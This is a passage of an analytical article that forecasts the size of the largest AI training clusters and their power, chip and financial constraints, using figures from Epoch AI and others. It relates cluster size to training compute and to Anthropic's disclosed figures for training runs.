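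Speed per watt was close to the forecast. The paper's figures imply 833 H100-equivalents per megawatt of facility power, and Colossus 2 had between 780 and 980. Nearly all of the error came from power, because xAI assembled about twice as much as the trend predicted. Power at the largest site is harder to extrapolate than speed per watt because it depends on what a single company decides to build, whereas speed per watt depends on chip generations that designers plan years ahead.

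Forecasts of this kind also depend heavily on which machine they start from. The table applies the same growth rate, 2.5-fold a year, to three machines that each held the record.

| Starting machine | H100-equivalents at 16 bits | Forecast for June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summit, June 2019 | 3,492 | 2.1 million |
| Meta's largest cluster, June 2024 | 24,576 | 154,000 |
| Colossus, March 2025 | 200,000 | 630,000 |

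The record rose eightfold in the nine months between the second machine and the third. A forecast made just before such a jump will be far too low, and one made just after it may be too high. Colossus was a fairly lucky choice of base.

Small differences in the yearly growth rate produce large differences by 2030. If Colossus 2 now has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the leading site in June 2030 would have 14 million at 1.9-fold yearly growth, the rate from Summit to Colossus. It would have 37 million at 2.5-fold growth and 98 million at 3.3-fold, the rate of recent single-site records. The paper's figure of 20 million is near the bottom of this range.

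### Power and local opposition

Pilz and colleagues expected power to become the main constraint. They thought a 2-gigawatt cluster would probably be feasible in 2028, but that a 9-gigawatt cluster in one place by 2030 would run into problems with permits, equipment supply and local communities. For comparison, New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts.

Because Colossus 2 needs roughly 1.5 to 1.9 gigawatts, growth of about 1.6-fold a year would now be enough to reach 9 gigawatts. That is well below the recent 2.3-fold rate that Epoch AI found for the IT power record.

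*AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026), a report from the energy research firm BloombergNEF, counts more than 23 gigawatts of data center IT capacity under construction worldwide at the end of September 2025. That is more than the 15.7 gigawatts at all of Epoch AI's sites in December 2026, but it includes data centers that aren't for AI.

Proposals are a much weaker guide than construction. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects developers to build half of the proposed data centers above 100 MW, and half of those to reach their planned power. It concludes that about 25 percent of the planned power will be used. That seems slightly too pessimistic, because sites that fall short would still use some power.

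Local opposition has grown without reducing the number of proposals. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) lists power shortages, supply problems, local opposition and new legislation as growing obstacles, but counts 84 new proposals above 100 MW in the first half of 2026. Opposition could have a large effect later, since developers announce a project long before they need all its permits.

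### Chips and money

Chip supply probably won't limit the largest site. Pilz and colleagues estimated that the industry would make between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips in 2030, so a cluster of 2 million would take between 1 and 27 percent of that year's production. The low estimate is already out of date. It starts at 2 million chips a year and grows 1.3-fold annually, which gives 2.6 million for 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, up about 65 percent from the quarter before. At that rate it would ship 3.2 million a year, more than the low estimate for the whole industry.

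Supply is more likely to limit the AI developers as a group. Their computing capacity has been growing faster than the world total because they have been taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI points out that this can't continue forever, and that their growth will eventually depend on total chip production. If the five leading developers' capacity grew 3.5-fold a year while the world's grew 2.6-fold, their share would rise from about 31 percent at the end of 2025 to 100 percent in about four years. Their growth must slow before then unless chip production speeds up.

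The 2030 cluster would cost about $290 billion, including the $90 billion that Pilz and colleagues allow for the facility. Arnold expects the 14 largest publicly owned data center operators to invest close to $750 billion in 2026, up from just under $450 billion in 2025. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the hyperscalers alone at nearly $700 billion, though some of that pays for leases, power contracts and maintaining existing systems. A $290 billion site would take about 40 percent of the 14 operators' 2026 investment. Its owner would spread the cost over several years, so such a site is at least financially conceivable.

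It is less clear that total spending can keep growing at this pace. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the five hyperscalers' capital spending was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. Epoch AI also found that investment in computing infrastructure had risen from 0.7 to 1.4 percent of the US economy. If that investment grew 1.7-fold a year, like the spending in Arnold's report, it would reach roughly a tenth of GDP by early 2030, so growth in spending will very probably slow before then.

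However, finance doesn't seem to be the immediate obstacle for the leading developers, according to an August Epoch AI study of Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.1 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 compute plans are 'highly uncertain', analyst says*. Dina also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company could spend $750 billion on compute. Commitments of that size are uncertain because they depend on revenue that the company hasn't earned yet.

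### Epoch AI's site projections

Epoch AI forecasts individual sites from construction progress instead of extending a trend. Its June 2026 table has these future record holders:

| Site | H100-equivalents | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Goodnight | 2.0 million | October 2027 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million | November 2027 |
| Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million | January 2028 |

These projections are higher than the trend in the paper by Pilz and colleagues, which implies about 2.1 million for January 2028, but lower than Epoch AI's own trend for single-site records, which implies about 5.3 million. Epoch AI includes only sites already under construction, so it could be missing some that will open by 2028. It can't be missing many of the largest, because even the fastest builders need more than a year to turn empty land into a working site of that size.

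The dates for some of the June projections have since passed. The next table lists every site that Epoch AI expected to have at least 700,000 H100-equivalents by late November.

| Site | Projection made in June 2026 | Listed in late November |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million by July 1 | 1,112,000 |
| Abilene | 1.0 million by November 1 | 1,019,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | 1.0 million by October 1 | no more than 637,000 |
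| QTS Cedar Rapids | 990,000 by November 15 | no more than 637,000 |
| New Carlisle | 820,000 by June 21 | 818,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 740,000 by June 14 | 769,000 |

Four of the six arrived roughly as projected. The other two were missing from Epoch AI's top five, where the fifth site had 637,000, so they were either late or smaller than expected. Prometheus has since returned to the list with 770,000. The close agreement for the first four is limited evidence of accuracy, because Epoch AI makes the same assumptions about chips before and after a site opens. Still, this is a good record for forecasts of up to five months. The miss at Cedar Rapids is a reason for caution about 2027, when Epoch AI expected that site to take the lead.

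Projections for later years can change quickly. Tech Jack Solutions, summarizing Epoch AI's data from May, reported that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would be about eight times New Carlisle's size by 2027. Epoch AI's June table listed Fairwater Wisconsin at only 890,000 H100-equivalents in February 2027, with no larger figure after that.

### From cluster size to training compute

People often forecast clusters because they want to forecast AI models. The usual link between the two is a short formula for training compute, the total number of operations a developer uses to train a model:

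training compute = peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the cluster achieves in practice. Pilz and colleagues assume 40 percent. For Colossus in March 2025 and a run of 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the result is:

- 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ operations

This is close to the public estimate for xAI's Grok 4. *Power & grid demand*, which reproduces Epoch AI's data, lists the model at 10^26.7, or about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than any other model in its table. But the match is weak evidence for the formula, because outsiders may have used the size of xAI's cluster to estimate Grok 4's training compute.

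The formula also seemed to work for trends. The speed of leading company clusters grew 3.0-fold a year, and the largest training runs became 1.4 times longer each year. Multiplying the two gives 4.2, which matches the yearly growth in training compute that earlier researchers had found. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if runs kept lengthening at this rate, the largest runs of 2030 would last 16 months, longer than is optimal. If runs stop getting longer, clusters will have to grow faster to keep training compute on trend.

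Even in 2025, however, developers didn't use their largest clusters in full for a single training run. In the comparison described earlier, the leading company clusters were about ten times as fast as the largest runs required. Training compute can also fall while clusters grow. For example, the same table puts GPT-5 at 10^25.8 operations, about a sixth of the estimate for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5.

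### Anthropic's figures

In December 2026 Anthropic released data that developers normally keep secret. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that this total includes the later stages of training.

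Anthropic had enough capacity for far larger runs. At 40 percent utilization, Colossus would take about two weeks to perform 10²⁶ operations. All the chips Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, about 1.19 million H100-equivalents, could do the same work in two and a half days. A developer that spread the work over 90 days would need only about 32,500 H100s, or 4 percent of New Carlisle's present capacity.

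The word "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more without contradicting the statement. Nesov also guesses that the model whose pretraining Anthropic has delayed until January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. A 90-day run of that size would need nearly 500,000 H100s, so very large clusters may still matter for the biggest models.

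Most of the gap between capacity and training runs has ordinary explanations. One is that the same chips also run inference for customers. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Another is that developers run many experiments before the final training run, and the comparison by Pilz and colleagues leaves these experiments out.

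Shared use explains more of it. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the AI coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2. Microsoft and OpenAI share Fairwater Atlanta. The buildings at a site may also lack a common network, and then a single run could not easily use all of them.

At $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026), so one such run would take about 1.4 percent of that quarter's spending. Anthropic has also begun to publish how it divides its computing capacity, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. If other developers did the same, forecasters could use measured figures for the share that goes to training instead of guessing.

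Better algorithms have also reduced the need for very large runs. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute and that many recent gains came from algorithms, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models used under 10²⁶ FLOPs"). In Kaplan's data, reported by Radar Digital, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, because the company had improved the later stage of training. McCandlish still considers compute an important foundation for research. More chips allow more experiments, so cluster growth may speed up progress without producing larger runs.

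The size of the largest site is therefore best used as a rough upper limit on a single-site training run, but it can't be used to estimate how many organizations could carry out a smaller one. The 32,500 H100s in the example above need about 47 MW of IT power, and GB200s with the same capacity need 27 MW. Both are well below the 100 MW at which Epoch AI says sites become harder to find.

backslashN worries that this undermines proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require, which nobody has established. Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that rules for large AI developers apply from 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶. A developer could reach that lower threshold in 90 days with about 3,200 H100s.
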